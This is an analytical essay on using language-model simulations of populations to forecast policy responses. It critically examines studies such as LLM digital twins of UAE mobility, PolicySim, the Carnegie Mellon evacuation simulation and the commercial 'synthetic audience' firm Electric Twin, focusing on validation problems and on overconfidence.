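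One way round this is to estimate the correction from other policies. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) shows how to draw conclusions about a new task from earlier tasks that have both real and simulated data. The new task must be exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that it differs from them only by chance. This assumption may be reasonable for the next question in a regular poll, but it is much harder to defend for a city's first road charge. Governments often want to simulate a policy because it is unlike earlier ones.

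A guarantee of this kind can also hold on average but fail for the policy being tested. If 95% intervals contain the true value 99% of the time for nine in ten policies and 59% of the time for the rest, they contain it 95% of the time overall. An unfamiliar policy could well be one of those with 59% coverage.

The council could instead try the charge in one part of the city and use the answers of residents there to correct the simulator. These residents would be answering the right question, but they would not be a random sample of the city, so the council would have to assume that the simulator makes the same errors elsewhere.

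## Predicting how people's behaviour changes under a policy

A road charge gives a council cleaner air and faster buses only if residents drive less. Residents who tell a pollster they support the charge may keep driving, so the council has to predict what people will do. Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026), in *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, tried to predict how people's movements changed under the COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates. Their simulator's average error was about 21% lower than a statistical model's, but this advantage disappears if one of the six kinds of movement they measured is left out.

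### From ten personas to a whole country

Koaik and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm PwC, use "digital twin" to mean a copy of a population rather than of one real person. Their twin has ten personas, one Emirati and nine expatriates, each with an occupation, an income level and a low, medium or high perception of risk. For each date, they prompt Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with the persona, the date and a number from 0 to 100 for how strict the restrictions were. The model outputs six probabilities, such as the chance that this person will go to work, use public transport or stay at home.

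The prompt describes the policy only by that number, which comes from an index compiled at Oxford University. It leaves out whether schools were open and when the curfew began.

The real data came from Google's mobility reports, which compared daily activity in six kinds of places with a baseline from January and early February 2020. A probability of going to work is not the same thing as a percentage change in visits to workplaces, so the simulator has to convert one into the other. If $\bar{p}_{t,k}$ is the personas' average probability of behaviour $k$ on day $t$, the forecast is

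$$\hat{y}_{t,k} = \alpha_k\,\bar{p}_{t,k} + \beta_k$$

with extreme values cut off at fixed limits. The team chose $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ to fit the real data from April 2020 to March 2021. If the fit for workplaces gave 120 and −90, say, an average probability of 0.5 would become a forecast of visits 30% below normal.

The test used ten dates from October 2021 onwards. The competing statistical model used gradient boosting, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Its inputs were calendar information and the strictness index for the current day and up to four weeks earlier. The table gives each method's root-mean-square error, in percentage points.

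| Kind of place | Gradient boosting | Simulated population |
|---|---|---|
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Public transport stations | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Homes | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The statistical model's 70-point error for workplaces is so large that the model was probably badly specified or something had changed in the data. Without workplaces, the statistical model's average error is 24.9 points and the simulator's is 29.4. Koaik and colleagues suggest that the language model does better where people make deliberate decisions and worse where they follow routines. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and taking the bus is arguably as much of a decision as going to the park. The simulator did worst on public transport, which is discouraging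 for a council that hopes to move drivers onto buses.

Koaik and colleagues list "persistence", which assumes that tomorrow will be like today, as a baseline but report no result for it. They also don't compare their simulation with a straight-line fit of movement to the strictness index, which needs no language model. Only the date and the index change in the prompt from day to day, so comparing the two would show how much the personas add.

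### What the model could already have learned

Koaik and colleagues used separate dates for fitting and testing, which keeps the test data out of the conversion formula but not out of the language model's training data. The model came out years after the test period, and the prompt includes the country and the date. The training data very likely included news about the UAE's reopening in late 2021, and may have included Google's public mobility figures. The researchers don't give the model's training cutoff, though they acknowledge that later knowledge could introduce anachronisms.

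Even without memorizing any figures, the model could have benefited from learning that by October 2021 most people in the UAE had been vaccinated and were going out again. A forecaster in September 2021 could not have been sure of that. Removing the date from the prompt, or inventing a country with the same restrictions, would give some idea of how much this knowledge helped.

The team also varied the strictness of the simulated restrictions for a single day, 15 April 2020. The share of simulated people staying at home was 73% at a strictness of 60, 93% at the actual level of 90, and 95% at 100. These results are sensible, but nearly anyone could have predicted that stricter lockdowns keep more people at home. Koaik and colleagues treat the exercise as a check on plausibility, not an estimate of cause and effect.

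They propose using the same method for congestion charges, with traffic counts as the real data. But to fit the formula, the council would need traffic counts from days with different charges, and it has never had a congestion charge.

### Giving simulated people money

An agent simulation can follow a policy's effects further because one simulated person's spending becomes another's income. In *AgentSociety* (2026), Piao, Yan and colleagues simulated the lives of more than 10,000 agents and tested several policies on them, including a universal basic income. For the basic income test, they ran an economy with the demographic profile of Texas twice, with and without an unconditional $1,000 a month for every agent. The payments raised consumption and lowered depression. These results resembled those of a real trial, which the team took as evidence that the simulation was realistic.

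*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on the real trial, in which 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised measured spending by about $310 a month and reduced earned income by about $210, while net worth barely changed. Mental distress fell in the first year, but the organisers, quoted in Futurism, reported that this effect had faded by the second and third years.

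Matching the direction of these two effects is a weak test, because it is easy to guess that people with more money will spend more and feel better. A government would want to know the $310, the $210 and the fading, and the simulation's general fall in depression agrees only with the trial's first year. The two policies also differ, because a payment to everyone might push up rents, while payments to a thousand people scattered across two states can't. The trial therefore can't be used to check a simulation of that effect.

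A study of a smaller simulated economy suggests that the predicted amounts can be far off. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a copy of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal, where they worked, ran businesses and set prices. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, these agents still held 96.7% of the money. By two measures they had spent 3% to 4% of it, whereas real households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The comparison is a little unfair because the human estimates usually cover months, but the agents showed no sign that they were about to start spending.

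Money from tourists also stayed largely with businesses. When the researchers raised the arrival rate twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times but wages rose only 3%, and owners almost never changed a price. The researchers acknowledge that part of this may come from how they built the town. Replacing one language model with another changed every outcome they measured, and median wealth fell by 23%. This is more worrying for anyone hoping to use such results, because a finance ministry's forecast could depend on which model it chose.

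Larger simulations don't solve this. *S²-MAS* (2026) simulates 12 million households, based on survey data, deciding whether to postpone a purchase or borrow for it. *Persona Simulation Scales to 500 Million Households* (Voss, 2026) reports that the run took under four hours on 14 graphics processors, and that its decision model chose the right answer to 74.6% of consumer-finance questions in a held-out test. The model scored only 38.4% on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, so it probably does best on people who answer like most others. The test also checked only answers to questions, not whether people actually took out loans.

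### Letting an algorithm choose the policy

In these studies researchers chose a policy and observed the simulated response. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PolicySim*, reversed this for social media platforms. They specified an outcome and had an algorithm try one intervention after another on simulated users until it found those that worked best. (The same kind of search could look for the tax that people resist least.)

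The simulated users run on a small open-weight model that the team trained on real Twitter posts. In each round, the algorithm, a contextual bandit, chooses which posts to show to which users. One small neural network predicts how well each choice will work, and a second estimates how much too low that prediction might be. The algorithm picks the choices with the highest sum of the two, so it sometimes tries options it knows little about. It then updates both networks based on the simulated users' reactions.

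One objective was to get people with opposing views on anti-abortion legislation to interact without becoming abusive. The share of interactions between the two sides rose from 4% to 56%, and toxicity fell. In a separate test, the algorithm controlled how visible each user's posts were and cut the share of misinformed users from 40% to 24%.

The policy also moved average opinion from 0.014 to 0.376 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean support for anti-abortion legislation. The reward did not include average opinion, so the algorithm had no reason to avoid shifting it. Mixing the two sides did not require this shift, since a simpler search method raised cross-party interactions to 50% and left average opinion at 0.026, although toxicity went up. A platform that checked only its own objective would have judged the first policy a success, even though it moved users towards one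 side of the abortion debate.

Huang and colleagues found and tested the winning interventions only among simulated users, not real people. The trained model chose the same type of action as the real user, such as posting or sharing, about 66% of the time, compared with 61% before training. Testing on real people is more necessary after a search, because an algorithm that tries thousands of options will tend to select those whose effects the simulator exaggerates. For example, if simulated users are unusually polite to opponents, the algorithm will learn to start arguments that only simulated users would handle well.

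### Saying and doing

Critics doubt that a model trained on what people write can predict what they do. In Li and Ji's study, for example, simulated people's actions followed their beliefs about climate change much too closely. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) reports that simulated people also mind losses less than real people do and care less about future rewards. Both differences could lead the council to underestimate how many drivers would switch, because simulated drivers would be less bothered by losing £8 a day and less willing to buy an electric bike that pays for itself within a year.

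The usual reply is to adjust the simulated answers to fit observed behaviour. If 40% of simulated drivers in a similar city said they would give up driving when a charge began, and 10% of real drivers did, the council could divide its own simulated figure by four. Koaik and colleagues' formula does this more flexibly, and without it the error rises from 26 points to 78. But much of the 78 comes from treating a probability as a percentage change, so the comparison overstates the gap between stated and actual behaviour.

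Dividing by four works only if drivers in both cities exaggerate to the same degree. The gap between what drivers say they will do and what they do may be much smaller in a city with good buses than in one where the last bus leaves at seven.

Another response is to make simulated people live with the consequences of their choices, such as paying the charge from a budget or waiting for a bus in the rain. This seems more realistic than asking for their opinions, but a simulated budget only limits what agents can do and doesn't give them human preferences. The Pokhara agents had wallets, wages and shops, and still spent very little of their windfall.

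### Habits that change with the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an objection to economic models of his day that applies here too. A model describes how people behave, $y$, in given circumstances, $x$:

$$y = F(x, \theta)$$

Analysts estimate people's habits, $\theta$, from past data. But people formed those habits under the old policy, and the habits depend on the policy $\pi$, which we can write as $\theta(\pi)$. If the government changes the policy, the habits may change too, and the old estimate would then no longer apply. This problem is known as the Lucas critique.

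When petrol is expensive for a month, for instance, drivers may skip a few trips. Data from such months would suggest that an £8 charge will have a small effect. But a permanent charge gives people a reason to change jobs, share a car or move closer to work, and data from a temporary price rise wouldn't show those changes. The cash trial has the same limitation. Participants knew when the payments would stop, and Bartik and colleagues think this may partly explain why participants' sense of financial health declined over time. People with a lifelong income might spend it differently.

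Koaik and colleagues' formula illustrates the problem. They fitted it to a year that began before any vaccine was available, then applied it to a period when most people had been vaccinated. By then, the same level of restrictions may well have kept fewer people at home.

Supporters of agent simulation reply that simulated people can adapt. *ADAGE* (2025) accepts that the critique applies to agents with fixed rules, and proposes a framework in which agents and policy adapt to each other. Agents based on a language model can go further in one respect, because they can read about a permanent charge and consider moving house even if no driver in the data ever did. But what the model has learned about adapting also comes from text written under earlier policies. It is easy to show that agents change their behaviour, but the council needs evidence that they change it as real people would.

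*LLM Economist* (2025) offers a different remedy for the Lucas critique. Its planner searches for the best income tax on simulated American workers, who periodically vote on who should be planner. The paper argues that these votes mitigate the critique because the rules evolve along with the economy. Voting does let the workers influence policy, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate about how people react to a policy change, which was Lucas's concern.

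A more limited defence is that some policy changes are too small to alter habits. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) relays an argument by the economists Leeper and Zha that after a modest intervention the public would take a long time to notice that policy had changed, which would make short-term predictions safer. On this reasoning, a city that already has a charge could simulate raising it from £8 to £8.50 with some confidence. A city introducing its first charge could be less confident, because people would notice the change.

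### People who react to the forecast

Even an accurate forecast can make itself wrong once people hear about it. Suppose the council announces that 30% of drivers will leave their cars at home. Some of them will expect empty roads and decide to drive after all. If the share who actually stop driving is

$$s = 0.30 - 0.5f$$

where $f$ is the published forecast, then publishing 30% means that only 15% stop. The council can still publish a correct forecast, because if it announces 20%, then 20% stop.

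To find that number with a simulator, the council could show the simulated residents a forecast, use the result as the next forecast, and repeat until the forecast stops changing. In this example the forecasts would go from 30% to 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on towards 20%. The method depends on the 0.5, which measures how strongly people react to forecasts, and simulated residents could easily react more or less strongly than real ones. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, each forecast would be further off than the last.

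Keeping the forecast secret would avoid the problem, which is why Clotworthy wrote that Tito must not learn about the plum brandy. A city council would find it harder to justify charging residents on the basis of a forecast they are not allowed to see. The forecast would also be hard to keep secret. Once drivers' groups know that the council decides by simulation, they can campaign against the forecast or organise a boycott to prove it wrong.

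Some forecasts are meant to prevent what they predict. If a health ministry predicts full hospitals and people stay at home as a result, the forecast turns out wrong because the policy worked. The ministry should then judge the simulator by whether it predicted how people would respond to the warning.

### When simulated people influence each other

Koaik and colleagues' personas do not interact. Agent simulations let personas talk to each other, which adds errors that no test of separate answers would reveal. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* that groups of language-model agents left to themselves tend to drift towards consensus, whereas real-world disagreements persist.

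A slight tendency for simulated residents to agree with each other is enough to make a bitterly divided city look almost united. If every resident moves 10% of the way towards the average opinion in each round of conversation, the spread of opinion falls to 35% of its original size after ten rounds and to 12% after twenty. A council relying on this simulation would see no reason to prepare for protests.

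The agents may also change their minds for the wrong reasons. Le and colleagues took 121 proposals that one agent had persuaded another to accept, and replayed them under controlled conditions. Without the proposal, the second agent chose the action 5.8% of the time. This rose to 35.5% with the partner's full pitch and to 40.5% when the action was merely listed as an option, so the arguments seem to have added nothing. If simulated residents take up car sharing after a neighbour praises it, they may be responding to the mention of car sharing rather than to the neighbour's praise.

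Le and colleagues had models predict which groups would gain or lose from AI policies. A single prompt covering every group was more accurate than a separate agent for each. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own made almost no difference to accuracy.

Simulated agents do not always drift towards agreement. In *PolicySim*, their opinions on abortion spread further apart over the rounds, and a recommendation system strengthened the effect. Opinions on real social media may well spread apart in the same way, but the result could also come from the news stories Huang and colleagues gave the agents or the way they trained them. An analyst who sees opinions in a simulated population converge or diverge therefore has to find out whether the policy or the software caused the change.

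### The difficulty of checking

This is why some researchers regard validation (checking a model against the world it represents) as the main obstacle. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Only 12 used comparison with human data as a main form of validation. Le and colleagues, citing the review's later published version, report that 15 of the 35 relied solely on whether the results seemed plausible.

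Plausibility is a particularly poor test for language models, which are very good at producing plausible text. Older agent-based models were hard to check because a programmer could adjust their many settings until they fitted almost anything. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models are likely to make this worse, because nobody can fully explain why an agent acted as it did. They add that an apparent prediction may repeat history from the training data. They also mention a simulated version of Reddit in which agents followed earlier likes and dislikes more than people do. A researcher who checked only whether agents followed the herd would have counted the simulation as a success.

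Matching the overall result is not enough either, because different causes can produce the same total. Suppose traffic falls by 15% in both the simulation and the city, but in the simulation poorer drivers stop because they can't afford the charge, while in the city office workers stay at home. The simulation predicts the total correctly, but a council that used it to design a discount for poorer drivers would be addressing a problem that the charge hadn't caused.

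Larooij and Törnberg, in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, set a minimum standard for such checks. Researchers should test the outcome or mechanism that the model is meant to inform, use human data or preregistered experiments, and report results from several runs. A simulator has to be accurate enough for its purpose, not realistic in every respect. By this standard, Koaik and colleagues used the right kind of data but tested too few dates and only one language model. *PolicySim* provides plenty of evidence on whether its simulated users write like real ones, but none on whether its interventions would work on real users.

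No simulator can meet this standard in advance for a city's first road charge. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) argues that policymakers should therefore use simulations to explore possibilities instead of relying on them to predict the future. This could be worth doing for the council even with a mediocre simulator. If some simulated drivers start parking in the streets just outside the charging zone, the council can count the free spaces there before the charge begins, even if the simulated number of drivers is wrong.

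## An evacuation plan developed with 13,000 simulated people

From May 2024 to August 2025, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked with the university's emergency team on a plan for evacuating its graduation ceremony, using a simulated crowd to explore possibilities. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?*, report that the simulation influenced the team's volunteer training, evacuation procedures and planning for the stadium's exits. The simulation did not forecast what would happen in an emergency, and the study did not test whether the changes made anyone safer.

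### Five versions in 16 months

The officials were initially more worried about rumours than about exits. They wanted to know how students might misread an emergency announcement and spread false information online, so the researchers had GPT-4o play 100 students who received lockdown orders and posted about them. One anxious simulated student saw a dormitory restriction as a violation of rights and shared an outraged post. The wording of the order also affected which simulated students obeyed it.

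When the officials saw this in October 2024, they doubted that real students would behave this way. They also had no way to check, because students might discuss an emergency on private channels. One official warned that acting on such results could be dangerous and suggested starting with something less risky.

They settled on the graduation ceremony, the largest gathering on campus. A mistake there could still be serious, but the ceremony takes place every year, and anyone can watch the crowd leave.

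The second version put 500 simulated students in a rectangle with an exit at each corner. The students exchanged messages with friends and chose a corner to walk to. In early April 2025 the officials pointed out what was missing, including aisles, bottlenecks, people with disabilities, the volunteers who direct the crowd, and most of the roughly 10,000 people who attend.

The third version had 3,000 agents in a copy of the real stadium, with wheelchair users restricted to certain exits and volunteers in eight places. This time the officials began using it to plan. One senior director watched simulated students collide on their way to distant exits and concluded that volunteers at the bottom of the stadium would reach people too late and would be more useful beside the seats, where people decide which way to go. Another official wanted recordings for training volunteers, and the team used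 them before the ceremony in May.

The researchers then watched the ceremony. More than half of the people there were relatives and friends of the graduates, and the worst congestion formed around the family seating as graduates went to find their families. The simulation had not included families, so the volunteers had trained with recordings that left out most of the crowd and the main cause of the congestion.

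For the fourth version, the researchers added families who decided together where to go, which brought the total to nearly 13,000 agents and 50 volunteers. In June the officials compared the simulation with recordings and their own memories of the ceremony. The simulated crowd took about 20 minutes to leave, as the real one had, and jammed in similar places. In the fifth version, the researchers used this model to simulate a storm and a bomb threat with different announcements, volunteer positions and exits.

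### What the simulation changed

The officials cared most about how long it took for 80% of the crowd to get out. Opening an unused exit in the stadium's northwestern corner improved this time by 23%. An official also suggested an exit behind the stage, but the team dropped it because it did worse in the simulation. The researchers also proposed separate procedures for different kinds of emergency, and training volunteers to guide people who are far from a threat as well as those close to it.

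Li and colleagues say that the simulations informed both feasibility assessments and procedures that the team adopted. The team did not pursue every idea; a proposal for local police to take charge during bomb threats, for example, ran into institutional constraints. An official also corrected the researchers, calling the changes "process changes, not policy", because the policy was to protect life and that had not changed.

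It is unclear how much of this required a language model. By simple arithmetic, adding a fifth exit to four equally busy ones cuts the time by 20%, which is close to the simulated gain. The arithmetic can't show which location is better, but ordinary crowd software might. The language model only wrote the agents' messages and chose their destinations from a list of 12. Hand-written rules moved the agents, slowed them in dense crowds and gave a volunteer a 50% chance of making a passing group reconsider its exit. The benefit of moving volunteers therefore depends partly on that 50% figure, which the researchers chose. They leave a comparison with traditional agent-based models to future work.

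The 80% measure can also miss a small group's failure to evacuate. The researchers added 44 students with accessibility needs to the simulated crowd, about 0.3% of the total, and all 44 could fail to get out without changing the result.

The match with the real ceremony is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had rebuilt the simulation after watching that ceremony. Predicting how the next year's crowd would leave would have tested the simulation on an event that had not been used to build it. Even that test would only cover people leaving calmly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that fear and uncertainty may change how a crowd coordinates.

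### Why the officials came to trust it

Li and colleagues advise developers to start with a scenario that officials can check, and move on to unfamiliar ones once officials have some trust in the simulation. The officials did begin using the simulation to explore hypothetical emergencies once the ordinary exit looked right. But it may be less accurate for a bomb threat than for an ordinary exit, even if officials trust it for both. A simulator could get the ordinary exit right because its aisles and walking speeds are correct, and still get the bomb threat wrong because it misrepresents how frightened people behave.

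Their advice to show officials unfinished simulations has better support. People who know a job well often think of an important detail only when they see that someone has left it out. When an official saw all the agents moving smoothly at the same speed, she asked about people with disabilities who might need an exit with a ramp. Her question improved the plan even though the simulation was wrong, because it came from her knowledge of the stadium.

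They also recommend developing the simulation and the plan together, since each new version gave the officials ideas that required another version. This takes a lot of time from both sides. It also makes the result harder to judge, because nobody sets the question or the standard of success in advance.

### Exploring with *WhatIf*

The group's later system, *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), makes it easier to explore alternatives. Officials can pause a simulation of 12,278 people, move volunteers, block exits or rewrite an announcement, then watch what changes. They can also ask a simulated person to explain a decision, or return to an earlier moment and try something else. Five members of the same emergency team tested it on tornado and active-shooter scenarios.

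One of them noticed simulated people with accessibility needs crossing the whole stadium during the shooting, because only one exit was accessible to them. The team had not raised this problem in its earlier tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an emergency together. The exit restriction was already known, and the researchers had built it into the program, but the simulation made its consequence hard to miss.

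So an inaccurate simulator can improve a plan. Even if the agents had walked at the wrong speed and reacted to gunfire completely unrealistically, the stadium would still have needed another ramp, which anyone can confirm with a map. A wheelchair user could probably have pointed this out without a simulation, but the team in both studies was made up of officials, not people from the crowd being simulated.

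*Human-Simulation Interaction* traces the case for this kind of use to Steve Bankes, who in 1993 distinguished two ways of using models. An analyst can combine what is known into one model and treat it as a stand-in for the real system. If the uncertainty is too great for that, the analyst can run many plausible models and see which conclusions hold across them. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a classic example of learning from a model without forecasting. It showed that a mild preference for similar neighbours is enough to divide a city.

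In their individual sessions, the officials created 14 simulations and made 259 changes, such as adding police or obstacles. By Bankes's standard, this was only half of the exploring. To find out whether a plan was robust, they also needed to keep it the same and vary the assumptions, for example by giving volunteers a 20% or 80% chance of redirecting a group instead of 50%. Varying the prompt and the model matters too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, 2026) reports that small changes to personas and instructions shifted cooperation in a simulated game by up to 76 percentage points in one model. The same change shifted it by only one point in another model.

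### Moving pictures and confidence

An animated crowd can make people more confident than the evidence justifies. *The Propensity Effect* reports an experiment in which people judged traffic accidents from either computer animations or text with diagrams. The animations more than doubled hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was predictable. Some participants watched an animation of a driver's error that stopped before the accident. Roese and Vohs (2019) report that these people were far more likely than others to say they could see an accident coming.

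Those participants were not planning evacuations, but the same thing could easily happen to officials who watch a simulated crowd jam at a gate. *Hindsight Bias, Visual Aids, and Legal Decision Making* (Fessel and Roese, 2011) explains that visual reconstructions make events clearer while hiding gaps in the data. *WhatIf* has many such gaps. Its designers list parameters they had to assume, including the probability of a stampede and how much nearby police disrupt a shooter. They say the system is not meant to produce calibrated forecasts, but viewers get no reminder of that when they see a dot fall over on the screen.

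Explanations from simulated people add to the problem. One official interviewed agents who had run toward the shooter and learned that one of them was looking for a friend. The study found that stories like this would persuade colleagues more than statistics. But the model can write an equally moving explanation for a decision no real person would make. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting*, warn against treating vivid narratives as evidence of realism.

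One official found the agents' interview answers too similar. Another objected that the simulated people gathered in orderly groups during the shooting, when she expected panic. She traced this to the agents' tendency to decide as a group before moving. Her complaint is reasonable, and USC ICT's *ICT Research Presentation at EMNLP 2025*, which describes another active-shooter simulation, also notes that such agents often cooperate too much.

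But making the simulated crowd panic could also be a mistake. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, review decades of research and conclude that mass panic is rare and that survivors commonly help each other. Emergency professionals often believe in panic anyway, and programmers have built it into computer simulations. This belief has led authorities to withhold information from the public. The *WhatIf* users debated whether to send any announcement during a shooting. If the researchers changed the simulated crowd to panic because officials expected it, the officials might decide to say nothing and would think the simulation had confirmed their view.

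### Telling a better plan from a more confident team

The two studies provide little evidence on this. The university's official report on the 2025 ceremony credited the research with improving "immediate event safety", although there had been no emergency and the researchers had not measured safety. In *WhatIf*, the officials' joint session produced the fewest simulated deaths, but they had already practised on their own, and the number of deaths depended on assumed parameters. The study also had no comparison group, so a tabletop exercise of the same length might have produced the same ideas.

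A fair test would give similar teams the same amount of time, some with the simulator and some without, and have outside experts judge the plans without knowing which teams had used it. The university could also test some of its changes at little cost, for example by opening the northwestern exit at the end of an ordinary ceremony and timing the crowd. Li and colleagues suggest checking whether volunteers who train with the simulation behave differently in drills.

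A simulator's effect on an official's confidence can also be measured. Suppose an official expects the crowd to take between 15 and 30 minutes to leave, then narrows the range to between 19 and 21 after using the simulator. If the crowd takes 26 minutes, the simulator has made the official more confident and less accurate. The wording of a bomb-threat announcement is much harder to test this way, so officials should treat a simulated result about it as a reason to ask further questions, not as conclusive.

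### From a campus to a country

This was easier at the university because everyone wanted the crowd to get out quickly, the officials were willing to be corrected, and the same event took place every year. A national government that wants to simulate a cut in benefits has none of these advantages. Its opponents may reject the objective, and the cut may happen only once.

Asking officials what looks wrong is also riskier in a political dispute. At the university, officials asked for ramps and aisles. A minister who sees simulated claimants going hungry might say that real people would find work, and ask for a more "realistic" version. After a few rounds, the simulation would match the minister's view, so claimants would need a say in the corrections too. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation.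 Participation is much easier to arrange for a graduating class than for a country.

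## Synthetic publics offered to governments and political parties

Several companies now sell simulated populations, which they usually call "synthetic audiences", and some hope to sell them to governments. Ben Warner and Alex Cooper, who both worked in Downing Street on Britain's response to COVID-19, founded one of these companies, Electric Twin, in London. They think ministers would make better decisions if they could question a simulated public first. The customers the company has named so far are private businesses.

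### What Electric Twin sells

A customer supplies data about its audience, such as old surveys, and Electric Twin combines this data with language models to build simulated people. The customer's staff can type in a question and get an answer in seconds. Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, a company profile, lists advertising messages, product ideas and prices among the things customers can test. Warner told Silver Bulletin, for its article *AI polls are fake polls*, that the company might start with a lot of data on 5,000 people and predict how they would answer another question. In that case, the simulated people are digital twins of real ones. The system makes several predictions for each person, using different models and prompts, and averages them.

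A synthetic public may answer in seconds but can take much longer to prepare. neuroflash, a marketing company that competes with Electric Twin, reports that Electric Twin's team worked inside The Times for months to build a simulated readership. A council would also need suitable data about its residents and permission to use it.

### What the 96% measures

Electric Twin advertises an accuracy of "up to 96%". This sounds as if the system correctly predicts 96 people's answers out of 100, but Greenbook's profile gives the measure as "1-MAE", or one minus the mean absolute error. Survey researchers usually calculate this from the share of people who choose each answer. If a question has $K$ possible answers, $p_k$ is the real share choosing answer $k$ and $\hat{p}_k$ is the simulated share, then

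$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\hat{p}_k - p_k\right|$$

On this definition, a score of 96% means the simulated percentages are off by four points on average. Pew's digital twins were apparently off by about 12 points, so they would score about 88%.

A high score is easy to get on questions with many possible answers. Suppose a council asks residents to pick their main transport problem from a list of ten, and the real shares are 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. A program that has no data about the residents and predicts 10% for every problem is off by an average of eight points, so it scores 92%. If every resident chose buses and the program predicted that they would all choose potholes, it would still score 80%. With $K$ possible answers, the lowest possible score is $1 - 2/K$, so the 96% means little without the number of answers and the score of a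 simple guess.

A simulator with a high average accuracy can also make a few very bad predictions. If it is off by 3 points on nineteen questions and by 23 on the twentieth, its average accuracy is still 96%. A council's question about the road charge could easily be the one with the 23-point error.

According to neuroflash, the company tested its system on human answers kept out of training and scored 95.5% on 1-MAE and 92% on a stricter measure. People who answered the same question twice scored about 94% on the stricter measure. Digiday reports that The Times ran its own check with a tenth of its audience data held back and got 0.918. These are good results for a publisher that wants to know what its readers think of a podcast, but they don't show how well the system would predict views on a new tax for a government.

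Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a larger comparison, led by the London School of Economics. Researchers surveyed 7,755 people through seven commercial services and put the same questions to Electric Twin's simulated respondents. On most questions, the simulated results fell within the range of the human ones. But the services' results differed by 10 to 20 points on how people vote, so a simulated result could fall within that range and still be badly wrong. Electric Twin paid for the study, and Warner led it with Michael Muthukrishna, who is a paid adviser to the company, according to neuroflash. Warner has said that the study had "independent oversight", which is hard to reconcile with those ties.

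### Deciding without a survey

Warner's argument for using simulation in government comes from his time there. He told Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that his work on the prime minister's ten-point plan for a green industrial revolution raised many questions that no survey had covered. Whenever he asked for data, he was told there was no time to collect any. He also says the Treasury cannot test a tax idea in public without moving markets, so it has to announce the idea and hope it works.

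American law somewhat strengthens this argument. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency generally needs approval from the White House's budget office before it asks ten or more members of the public the same questions. Unless it qualifies for a faster route, it must invite comments on the survey for 60 days and then for another 30. The Act covers only questions to real people, so an agency could probably question ten thousand simulated people the same afternoon.

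But when a department has no time for a survey, the reason is often that it has no contract for one. Commercial pollsters can return results within days, and Britain's statistics office surveyed the public every week for much of the pandemic. In Warner's own example, his team bought survey data during the first lockdown under emergency procurement rules, but could not do so in the second and third because that route was no longer available. A department would have to buy a simulator through the same procurement system. If it can sign a contract for one in advance, it can also sign one for a panel of real people who answer questions at short notice.

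Secrecy is a better reason to simulate. A chancellor who is considering a new property tax can't poll the public about it without starting a rush to sell houses. But secrecy also prevents officials from calibrating the simulation against real responses to the proposal. A rough estimate may still be useful if they treat it as rough and would otherwise have only their own guesses.

### Which governments use it

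Warner says that selling to UK government departments is mostly a matter of getting onto procurement frameworks, the lists of suppliers they can buy from, and that "there's almost a whole industry just to get in". Simon Case, who led the Civil Service from 2020 to 2024, joined the company's ethics board in 2026, according to UKTN's *Former head of the Civil Service joins British AI startup*.

Electric Twin has named News UK, which publishes The Times, and Lebara, a mobile phone company, among its users, according to CMOtech UK. The Treasury and the energy department appear in Warner's interview only as bodies that could benefit. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) opens with the claim that governments are "increasingly turning to AI" to anticipate how communities will react, but doesn't name any government that has done so.

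*It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) relays a Spectator story that Morgan McSweeney, then the prime minister's chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. This second-hand account is the closest thing to a report of their use at the centre of British government. Key does not say which product he tried or whether it affected any decision. Steerpike, the Spectator's gossip columnist, separately reports that civil servants test proposals on AI replicas made by a company called Nostrada.ai, but these imitate ministers and not the public.

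Jon Nash, whose company Prime Radiant makes such tools, told Key that there is "very little appetite for anything synthetic" in policy work because it lacks credibility. His remark is notable because it goes against his commercial interest. Governments could be running small trials without announcing them, and armed forces have their own interest in simulated populations. But among civilian uses, the university evacuation plan is far better documented than any use by a national government.

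### What parties may safely simulate

Political parties face fewer procurement rules than governments and work to tighter deadlines. Prime Radiant told Key that it was building a tool for a British mayoral election to suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. Aaru, a New York company that simulates voters and consumers, says its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Neither claim comes with evidence of results. John Hagner, a Democratic pollster, told Silver Bulletin that if campaigns are using the method, they are "keeping it incredibly quiet".

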